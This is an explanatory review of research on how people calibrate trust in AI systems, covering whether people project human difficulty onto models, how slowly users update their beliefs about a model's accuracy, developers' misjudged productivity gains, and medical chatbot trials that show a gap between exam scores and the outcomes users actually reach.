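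To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues compared eight models' answers with the beliefs that BERT predicted people would hold. The score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when people expect a model to succeed on the questions it gets right and fail on those it gets wrong. The columns represent users who tolerate different levels of risk. A user with a 50% threshold relies on a model if she thinks it is more likely than not to be right, while one with a 99% threshold has to be almost certain.

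| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models at the 50% and 90% thresholds and lowest at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

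The table does show the reversal, but it is small and easy to over-interpret. At the 99% threshold, the score gives wrong answers 99 times as much weight as right ones. The researchers also divide it by the highest score the model could have reached, given its right and wrong answers. The last column therefore depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the wrong answers, and hardly at all on how many there are. On questions the model got wrong, people would on average have put its chance of success at a little over 60% for both GPT-4 and Alpaca, with GPT-4 only a point or two higher. A cautious user might still meet fewer mistakes with GPT-4 because it makes fewer. The beliefs also came from BERT's predictions, not from people deciding whether to use these models.

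A smaller comparison gives more direct evidence that people misjudge AI in particular. Respondents saw answers to chemistry and logic questions from people and language models, without knowing which were which. When respondents were more confident that a person would answer the next question correctly, that person was more likely to do so. For language models, the link between confidence and accuracy was much less clear. However, the human answers came from only 15 people, and the questions came from two tasks.

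### Errors on easy tasks and willingness to pay

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether mistakes on easy tasks also reduce reliance. They had 577 people watch an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams of connected boxes from written requests. The researchers planned the errors in advance, so that one, three or five diagrams were wrong, and these were either the simplest or the most complex.

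Participants then received new diagrams to reproduce, and for each one they bid for the chance to use the tool. They earned $0.50 if the tool succeeded. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them. Someone who expects a 90% success rate and cares only about the average payoff should bid $0.45.

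| Errors in ten diagrams | Bid justified by the success rate shown | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 |

As expected, people bid less after seeing more errors. But their bids changed much less than the success rates did, which resembles the poor resolution that Lee and See described. Bids are an imperfect guide to expectations, because participants had to write their own requests and some may have disliked the risk of losing money.

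Which diagrams were wrong mattered less. The average bid was $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.16). But participants' questionnaire ratings of what they expected to gain from AI changed 0.09 points less favourably after errors on easy diagrams than after errors on hard ones (p = 0.036).

The result for expectations is weaker than it first appears. The researchers used a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07. The questionnaire also asked about AI in general, with statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity", rather than how often this tool would succeed. A person could become less enthusiastic about AI without changing her estimate of how likely the tool is to succeed on the next diagram.

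The result for bids doesn't rule out a modest effect. The margin of error is about two cents, so easy errors might have lowered bids by as much as three cents more than hard ones, which is about the drop caused by two extra errors. Anthis and colleagues also suggest that their bidding method may have hidden an effect. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) did find a link between beliefs and use. People who believed more strongly that an AI would be right were more likely to hand it a task.

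Anthis and colleagues' main explanation is that users care whether they can see the pattern in a tool's errors, even if the pattern is unlike a person's. A calculator is far better than people at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but people rely on it because they know what it can do. In the experiment, the errors all fell at one end of the scale and the diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty, so the pattern was easy to spot.

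The averages could also hide such learning. The new diagrams included two easier ones, four of medium difficulty and two harder ones. A participant who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams could have bid less for the easier ones and more for the harder ones, leaving her average unchanged. Analyzing bids for the easier and harder diagrams separately would test this explanation.

The results may differ from those for Dewey because the mistakes were of a different kind. A wrong diagram with three boxes is a little more surprising than a wrong diagram with seven, but baby food is a bizarre answer to a question about car seats. The number of examples may also matter, since Dreyfuss and Raux's participants revised a mathematics forecast after one answer, while the participants shown diagrams had seen ten and could rely on a rough success rate.

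Prior exposure to material about AI may also matter. After five errors, people who rarely or never read or watched such material bid significantly less if the errors were on easy diagrams, but people who did so more often showed no such difference. The pattern remained after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, but they had not predicted it. If it replicates, people who know least about AI would be the most likely to judge it by human standards.

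### Human difficulty and later models

The experiments on projection used ChatGPT 3.5 and GPT-4, which are now historical models, and have not kept up with newer ones. The closest successor, *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026), used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Anthis and colleagues staged their tool's errors, so they did not measure what people expect of a particular model.

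He et al. studied decisions with no correct answer, such as how much risk to take or how generous to be. Participants made their own choices and then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. Participants also tended to predict that GPT-4o would choose what they had chosen. The researchers found no evidence that people with more experience of generative AI predicted its choices more accurately.

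In their theoretical model, a better AI can harm people who project. Suppose that a user is willing to let an AI choose for her if its choice is within $10 of her own, but she notices only half of any gap. When the real gap is $30, she perceives $15 and decides for herself. If developers cut the gap to $16, she perceives $8 and lets the AI decide, although the real gap still exceeds her $10 limit.

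Research on newer models shows that the flat relationship seen in 2023 between human difficulty and model performance is not general. *RIDE* (2025) compares the difficulty ratings of 2,000 mathematics questions with the accuracy of 35 models and reports a correlation of −0.52, so models tended to do worse on questions that are harder for people. *HUME* (2025) compares human and model scores on 19 combinations of task and language and reports a correlation of 0.47 for GPT-5, so the model tended to score higher where people did.

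With correlations of this size, how hard a problem is for people is a useful but rough guide to how well a model will do on it. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants were wrong to lower their forecasts for ChatGPT 3.5 on hard problems, but the same forecasts might be about right for another model. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that human intuitions about how AI performance carries over from task to task are "dramatically off the mark". The correlations suggest that this claim is too strong for mathematics, at least for the models in *RIDE*.

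The relationship between human and model difficulty also varies with the task and the way a model works. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which combines studies of AI that marks short written answers, found no reliable link between how well human markers agreed on a question and how well an AI's marks matched theirs. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), which uses nationwide error rates from ten years of Korean university entrance exams in mathematics, found that extra computing for reasoning changed which problems models solved as well as how many, and that performance recovered on the problems hardest for students. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) concludes that human and model difficulty diverge as models become better at reasoning. If so, judging models by what people find hard would become less reliable as models improve.

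Results from 2026 include large mismatches, in both directions, between the problems people can solve and those models can solve. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on puzzles that more people had solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human attempts had failed. The researchers inspected these puzzles and found no single reason for the mismatch.

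Conversely, tasks that are easy for people often remain hard for agents, according to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks such as filing an expense claim. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found a wider gap when it tested six models in July on visual tasks such as counting the loops in a tangle. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%, although it ranked highly on reasoning and coding tests. Someone who judged it by its ability to count loops would have trusted its coding far too little.

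## Whether using a system corrects a mistaken belief about it

First impressions of a system can change, because each task a user gives it provides new evidence. In the experiment with overstated and understated product pages, three tasks moved people's opinions of a model in the right direction, but those opinions couldn't be compared with a success rate. Other researchers have asked people for estimates they could check, such as the chance that an AI's next answer will be right or the time it will save. Their results suggest that use corrects some beliefs slowly and others hardly at all.

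### Belief updating over ten trials

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju had 240 American adults work with what looked like one AI assistant on three kinds of task. Participants judged whether sentences were grammatical, planned one-day trips and answered questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the AI to get 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the trips and 90% of the picture questions right. Each person did ten trials of each task, and the order of the tasks varied between participants.

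On each trial, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. Either way, they then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time.

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which such a belief should change. A common version treats the starting belief as a record of imagined earlier trials. Suppose a user's starting belief is worth 7 successes in 10, and she then sees the AI succeed on 4 of 10 real trials. She should add the two records together:

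(7 + 4) / (10 + 10) = 55%.

A firmer belief should change less. If her belief had been equivalent to having seen 70 successes in 100 trials, the same ten trials should have lowered her estimate only to 74/110, or about 67%. To measure how firmly participants held their beliefs, the researchers asked them at the start of each task what they would think if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong.

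People changed their beliefs in the right direction, but by only about half as much as Bayes' rule implies (0.52 of the full adjustment). The user in the example should lower her estimate by 15 percentage points. If she makes half that adjustment, she lowers it by 7.5 points and still expects the AI to be right 62.5% of the time.

The figure of one half is less precise than it looks. It is based on 3,430 changes of belief, fewer than half the total, because the researchers excluded people whose answers to the hypothetical questions failed quality checks. Looser inclusion rules gave similar figures, between 0.47 and 0.49. But people may answer hypothetical questions carelessly, and random error in their answers could make updating look slower than it was.

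The reason people update too little also matters. They may always shift their belief half as far as they should, or they may count each new result as half a result, perhaps because they pay it only partial attention. The table shows the same user's belief in each case if the AI keeps succeeding 40% of the time.

| How the user updates | Belief after 10 trials | Belief after 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
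| Full Bayesian adjustment | 55% | 43% |
| Half of the Bayesian adjustment | 62.5% | 56% |
| Each result counts as half a result | 60% | 45% |

The two kinds of slow user are hard to tell apart after ten trials, but after a hundred, one has nearly caught up while the other still over-trusts the AI by 16 points. The experiment stopped at ten trials per task, so it cannot show which of them is more like a real user.

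### Carry-over from one task to another

Participants' beliefs about the AI also carried over from one task to the next. An estimate of the AI's accuracy that was 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting estimate 3 to 4 points higher in the next, depending on the statistical model. Suppose one person finishes the picture questions expecting the AI to be right 90% of the time, and another expects 60%. The AI gets only 30% of the grammar questions right, but the first person would probably start them with an estimate roughly 9 to 13 points higher than the second person's.

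Some of this link could reflect personality, since people who generally trust machines will report high beliefs throughout. Each extra point on a five-point scale of trust in automation went with a starting belief about 8 points higher. But the researchers' main model accounted for stable differences between people. When they left participants' closing beliefs out of the analysis, the AI's real accuracy on the previous task also predicted the next starting belief. That accuracy depended on the randomly assigned order, so experience does seem to carry over.

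Biswas and colleagues treat this as a departure from rationality, because a rational user would start afresh with each unrelated task. That standard is too strict for people who don't know whether the tasks are unrelated, and participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had set the accuracy on each task separately. If systems that do well on one task tend to do well on another, a good result on the first is evidence about the second. Suppose reliability varies about as much on one task as on the other, and the correlation between them is 0.3. The best guess about reliability on the second task would then rise by 3 points for every 10-point rise in measured reliability on the first, and participants adjusted by roughly that much.

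Whether 0.3 is a good guess depends on the pair of tasks. A model that corrects grammar well can probably also polish an email, but it is much less clear that the model can plan a journey with four constraints. Claude Fable 5's skill at coding was a poor guide to how well it could count loops. Carry-over does the most harm when one chat window offers many unrelated functions and doesn't show users where their experience stops being relevant.

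These beliefs also predicted reliance. If one participant let the AI answer half the time, the researchers' estimates imply that another with the same self-confidence but a belief in the AI 50 points higher would let it answer about 72% of the time. Someone with the same belief in the AI as the first participant but 50 points more self-confidence would let it answer only about 32% of the time. The link between belief and reliance was weakest for the picture questions, where most people were already letting the AI answer.

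### Software developers in early 2025

Participants in that experiment saw the correct answer every time, which is unusually good feedback. A trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, shows what people learned in their own jobs without it. The trial concerned their beliefs about how much time AI tools saved them rather than how often the AI was right, though unreliable output was one reason the tools slowed them down.

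In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each. For each task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time.

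| Estimate | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

The measured slowdown has a wide margin of error, from 2% to 39%. Even if the true slowdown were 2%, the developers' final estimate of a 20% speedup would be wrong by 22 percentage points. Their estimate had fallen by only four points, from 24%. This change is a rough measure of learning, since the 24% averages forecasts for single tasks and the 20% is a judgement about the whole study.

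The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the time those tasks took (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they could generally tell which tasks would be long. But they were wrong about how AI affected that time, even though the slowdown was present in the hours they had logged themselves.

Screen recordings suggest that the time went to writing prompts, waiting, and checking the output. With AI, developers spent a larger share of their time on these tasks and a smaller share writing code and looking things up. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and one reported wasting at least an hour on an attempt he then threw away.

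The developers did not have to use AI when it was allowed, so any who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped. Becker and colleagues think over-optimism probably led to overuse. Some developers may also have accepted a slower method because it took less effort, as a few reported. That could explain why they kept using the tools, but not why they believed they had saved time. The researchers found no clear sign of improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor.

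### The 2026 follow-up and current estimates

The slowdown was measured with AI tools from the first half of 2025, among developers who knew their large, old projects very well, and is not a current estimate. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time among the returning developers (margin from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the new ones (margin from 15% less to 9% more).

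METR considers even these figures unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. The missing developers and tasks are likely to be those for which AI helps most, so the true time saving was probably larger than the experiment showed. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

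*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to adjust for the missing tasks and developers. It estimates a speedup of about 20%, using assumptions that its author chose to favour large effects, not as a best guess.

Evidence from 2026 points to larger gains, but none of it comes from a randomised trial. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Questions about the value of their work gave lower medians, between 1.4 and 2 times. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding used to fill half of a researcher's time and AI sped up nothing else, a standard economic model implies that total output rose by a factor of

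8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

Kwa settles on about 2.5, which some colleagues dispute. The figure would be lower if AI writes wordier code or if much of the extra code is barely useful. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is newer, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) found that AI raised coding productivity across 718 firms, but that slower code review kept some of the gain from reaching finished software.

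AI therefore probably speeds up most developers now, but nobody has measured the gain well. The best experimental figure is the 18% time saving among returning developers in late 2025, which is probably too low for late 2026. Self-reports of threefold gains are probably too high, because developers in the first trial greatly overestimated their own gains.

### Time savings on simple tasks

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, looked for the same error in everyday chatbot use. Their three studies, with 2,691 people, used short tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medalist. One group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without AI, and other people then did the tasks.

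| | Without AI | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted their own speed well but badly misjudged the chatbot's. The actual saving of 7.5 seconds could be due to chance. On the easier tasks, AI made people about 10 seconds slower, partly because writing the prompt took so long. The predictions and the timings came from different people, so the study shows that the average belief was wrong, but not whether any one person's was.

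The third study is the most direct evidence on whether using AI corrects the error. Participants were randomly assigned to do two tasks either with AI or alone, then chose whether to use AI for two more easy tasks. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. They were also more likely to believe that AI was faster for the later tasks.

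Yu and colleagues conclude that using AI made people's beliefs less accurate. The results could also mean that AI use changed nothing and that the people who worked alone discovered how quick the tasks were. A third group that made predictions before doing any tasks would help distinguish these explanations. In either case, people who did two tasks with AI learned less about its speed than those who did them alone.

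### Missing feedback

Users can learn only from errors they notice. Suppose an assistant is 60% reliable and a user spots half of its mistakes. To her it appears to succeed

0.60 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 80%

of the time. If her starting belief was worth 7 successes in 10, a hundred tasks and perfect Bayesian updating would take it to 87/110, or 79%. She began by over-trusting the assistant by 10 percentage points and now over-trusts it by 19. Practice helps more where mistakes are obvious, as when a program refuses to run, than where they surface weeks later or never.

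Under-trust can persist simply because people stop seeing the system's results. For example, an assistant might be 80% reliable, and a user might give it a task only if she expects it to succeed more than half the time. She starts with the belief she would have if she had seen it succeed in 3 of 5 attempts. If its first attempt for her fails, as it will for one user in five, her estimate drops to 3 in 6 and she stops using it. She then sees no further results that could correct her belief. Human projection makes this more likely when the assistant fails at a task that people find easy. Participants in the scripted experiment could not get stuck in this way, because they saw the AI's answer even when they had not relied on it.

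Judging time saved is harder still, because it requires knowing how long the same task would have taken without AI. People rarely do a task twice, and with AI they also take on work they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher who uses AI to build a chart viewer in an hour, when it would have taken her a day by hand, may feel that she has saved a day, although she would never have built it without AI. METR (2026) examined 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members' work with a coding agent and estimated that the staff had finished those tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast as an engineer without AI. It treats these figures as upper limits on the real gain, partly because people use AI for work they would not otherwise have done. Professional analysts have the same difficulty. When Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed coding work up to June 2026, it had to rely on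 language models' guesses about how long unaided engineers would have taken.

Even a developer who flipped a coin to decide whether to use AI on each task might not learn whether it saved her time. With 246 tasks, METR estimated a slowdown of between 2% and 39%. An average participant did only about 15 tasks, and because the margin of error grows roughly with the square root of the reduction in tasks, hers would be about four times as wide. Her records would be compatible with anything from AI cutting her time by a third to AI more than doubling it, so she may reasonably rely on how fast the work felt.

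Systems also change while people are learning about them. Suppose a user has seen an assistant succeed on 60 of 100 tasks, and an update then raises its reliability to 90%. If she sees 18 successes in the next 20 tasks and adds them to her old record, she will expect a success rate of 78/120, or 65%. Her estimate would be closer if she counted the old record as only 10 tasks with 6 successes, which would give 24/30, or 80%. But she would need to know that something important had changed, and companies often update products without making this clear to users.

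In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first trial accepted that AI might have slowed him down a few months earlier, but found this much harder to believe of the newer models. He may well have been right. A developer who believed in June 2025 that AI was saving her 20% of her time was probably mistaken. If she still believed it at the end of the year, she may have been close to the truth, because the tools had changed.

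Published measurements may correct mistaken beliefs that personal experience does not. In METR's survey, its own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR leans towards the explanation that they knew about the 2025 trial and lowered their estimates accordingly. But AI may also help less with their work, or they may have given too much weight to an old result.

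## Medical exam scores and advice to real users

People who ask a chatbot about a symptom may know only that such systems pass medical exams, and it is natural to conclude from this that the chatbot will give them good advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested that conclusion in a randomised trial led from the University of Oxford, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

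### The Oxford trial

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two of ten short medical scenarios. In one scenario, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends. Participants imagined they were the patient, chose the health service they needed on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had led them to that choice.

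Three doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the right service. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. A participant's answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the combined list.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot built on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, without knowing which. The control group used whatever sources they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

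| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the three models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group did better than the chatbot users at naming conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times as high. The chatbot users succeeded at most 34.5% of the time, which corresponds to odds of 0.345/0.655, or about 0.53. Multiplying by 1.76 gives odds of about 0.93 for the control group, so its success rate was at most 0.93/1.93, or about 48%.

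No chatbot group chose the right course of action significantly more or less often than the control group, and about 43% of all responses were right. With 600 responses in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is five to six percentage points, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgently the patient needed care.

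The drop from 94.9% to under 34.5% probably exaggerates how much worse people did with the models than the models did alone. The scoring did not penalise wrong guesses, so a longer list of conditions was more likely to include a right one, and participants listed only 1.33 on average. The question about the course of action is a fairer comparison because everyone had to pick a single option, and the models outscored their users on it by about 12 points. But the models alone chose correctly only 56.3% of the time, so a passing exam score was a poor guide to this task even without a user involved.

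### Where the advice was lost

To find out where the process failed, Bean, Payne and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant medical conditions. On average, the models' responses included at least one in 68.6% of conversations.

| Stage | Share with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model reads the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model talks to a participant | 68.6% |
| Participant gives a final answer | Under 34.5% |

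About 26 points were lost when participants described the case to the model, and at least 34 more were lost after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. More than half of the loss therefore came from what participants did with the advice.

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* lists three causes: users did not know what information to give, small changes in wording led to very different answers, and users struggled to separate good advice from bad.

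The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that about half of the mistakes seemed to be "user error". That is a harsh description, since patients often don't know which symptoms matter and doctors learn to ask about them. The share is also uncertain, because a sample of 30 is compatible with anything from about 36% to 71%.

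The most serious example of sensitivity to wording involved a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. Two participants described the symptoms in very similar messages, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Neither participant could have known that a slightly different message would have produced the opposite advice.

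The models also mixed good and bad suggestions. They mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking at random from the model's suggestions. Two participants seem to have judged the chatbot as they would a person, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others were more careful, including one who withheld a symptom and later used it to check the model's suggestions.

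### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean, Payne and colleagues then examined whether exam scores would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions, and compared each model's scores with its users' results. The models usually reached the pass mark of about 60%. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

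The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with users' results, so they didn't indicate which scenarios would cause trouble. This is partly because some scores were based on few questions. Only six concerned tinnitus, so a single question changed that score by 17 points. But small samples can't explain why users' success at naming conditions was below the exam score for all 30 combinations of model and scenario.

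An exam question leaves out much of the work of a consultation, because its writer has already chosen the relevant symptoms and put them in medical terms. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a patient's own account and such a prepared case the "preformulation gap". Doctors close it by taking a history, asking about the patient's symptoms and past health. The paper cites a 1975 study in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and history alone matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients. A model given a finished case therefore already has most of what it needs. The exam also ends when the model answers, whereas in the trial the larger loss came after the model's answer.

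The researchers had GPT-4o play a patient without medical knowledge, which should test more of the conversation. The simulated patient talked to each model and answered the same two questions as the human participants. Over 300 conversations, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, both well above the human participants' rates.

The simulated patients also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. Their scores for naming conditions were unrelated to the human scores, and their scores for the course of action were only weakly related. A likely reason is that a language model told to play a layperson still describes symptoms clearly and understands the reply, and ten copies of one model vary less than ten people do.

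### The limits of the trial and newer systems

The participants worked from written scenarios and were not ill themselves. A person with a real headache can feel whether it is getting worse and might describe it better than they did, though fear might also make the description less clear. The scenarios covered common conditions, so the results may not apply to rare ones.

The models were also old by the time the trial appeared. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, about 16 months before publication. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Star that the company had phased out the tested model and that its current models were significantly better at health questions. Rebecca Payne, the trial's lead doctor, said in Oxford's announcement that "AI just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". The trial supports this for three models from 2024 but can't establish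 it for those available in 2026. The researchers are more cautious in the paper, where they expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but leave open whether their users will benefit.

Newer models give good advice when researchers test them alone. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended exactly the right level of care in 116 of 150 responses (77.3%) about breathing problems. It recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4.7% of responses, and in 8% of those about high-risk cases. These scenarios differ from those in the Oxford study, so the gap between 77.3% and 56.3% does not measure progress.

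*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, addresses the information that patients leave out. It randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app to describe their own symptoms to one of five chatbots, all built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One chatbot let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, while the other four interviewed the user before offering possible diagnoses. The interviewing chatbots were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led one, and each of them outperformed it. Fixed questions from medical training worked about as well as questions the model chose.

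Since all five chatbots used the same model, the improvement came from how they ran the conversation. This supports the Oxford researchers' view that the models had more medical knowledge than users drew out. The accuracy figures are based on the 1,228 participants, fewer than one in ten, who reported a diagnosis from a health professional.

Breda and colleagues also compared the chatbots' lists of up to five diagnoses with lists that clinicians wrote from the same conversations. The chatbots' lists were more likely to include the right diagnosis (odds ratio 2.56). The clinicians could only read the transcripts and could not ask questions, so this does not show that the chatbots would beat a doctor in a consultation. It also does not show what users concluded. A user given an accurate list of five conditions still has to choose among them, and the Oxford participants lost the most accuracy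 at that step.

Other results on behaviour are mixed. Xi (2026), in the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, reports that a dedicated symptom assessment platform studied by Cotte and colleagues reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of care. Giving AI to health workers instead of patients does not guarantee a benefit either. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial with 9,691 patients in 16 Kenyan clinics. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had help from a language model and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. The difference was not significant after adjustment.

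### Trust in medical chatbots

The Oxford trial measured participants' decisions, and its main results do not show whether they trusted the chatbot the right amount. Participants rated their confidence in each answer and their trust in language models, but the main results do not compare those ratings with accuracy. A participant who ignored a correct suggestion may have trusted the chatbot too little, and one who accepted a wrong suggestion may have trusted it too much, but both would appear in the results as a wrong answer.

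*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF, in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. This figure doesn't measure how much they trusted the information.

Yun and Bickmore (2025) asked about trust more directly in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*. The 297 people they surveyed online gave similar trust ratings to chatbots, search engines and other sources. Only 63 had used chatbots for health information. About 48% of these users had followed the advice and about 19% had checked it elsewhere, both lower rates than for search engines, health websites, forums and social media. Cautious users would be expected to follow advice less often but check it more often, so these results are mixed evidence of caution. Both percentages are also imprecise because so few respondents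 had used chatbots this way.

A chatbot can also increase people's confidence in themselves. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a basic chatbot with two that guided users through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Google offered the study to 5,960 American adults. Users of the guided versions more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask, and independent clinicians rated those conversations as more comprehensive, so the confidence had some basis. But participants answered the survey right after the conversation, before they could find out whether the preparation had helped.

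Professional training does not remove the risk of relying on wrong advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 doctors on questions about skin conditions. The researchers did not tell them that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. The model made the doctors more accurate overall, but they also relied on it when they should not have.

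None of this measures how an exam score changes a patient's expectations. The experiment with overstated and understated product pages suggests that published scores can affect opinions of a model, so it is plausible that exam results cause over-trust in medical chatbots. But participants in that experiment did not read medical scores or estimate a success rate.

### Construct validity

In test design, "construct validity" means how well a score supports a claim about what the test is supposed to measure. A high MedQA score is reasonable evidence that a model can answer medical exam questions, but the Oxford trial shows that it is poor evidence that patients will make good decisions with the model's help.

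*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), which has the same lead author as the Oxford trial, reports that this problem is common. For the paper, 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| Feature of the benchmark | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defines what it is trying to measure | 78.2% |
| Presents evidence of its construct validity | 53.4% |
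| Draws on human exams or other existing sources | 38.2% |
| Compares its results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Exams can mislead as tests of models because they were written for people. A mathematics exam that bans calculators, for example, uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers. Bean, Kearns and colleagues recommend that developers define precisely what they are measuring, choose questions that represent the whole range of tasks, and check whether the answer format itself affects the score. Their review does not cover benchmarks from 2025 and 2026, and two reviewers judging the same paper agreed only moderately.

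A dispute over ChatGPT Health, the consumer health tool OpenAI launched in January 2026, shows how much the answer format can matter. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave the tool 60 written cases in 16 variations each. It had to choose one of four urgency levels without asking questions. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

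The 64 responses came from only four cases covering two illnesses, and 28 of the 33 errors concerned a severe asthma attack. In another test with textbook emergencies such as strokes, ChatGPT Health made no such error in 128 responses. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often it would miss emergencies in general.

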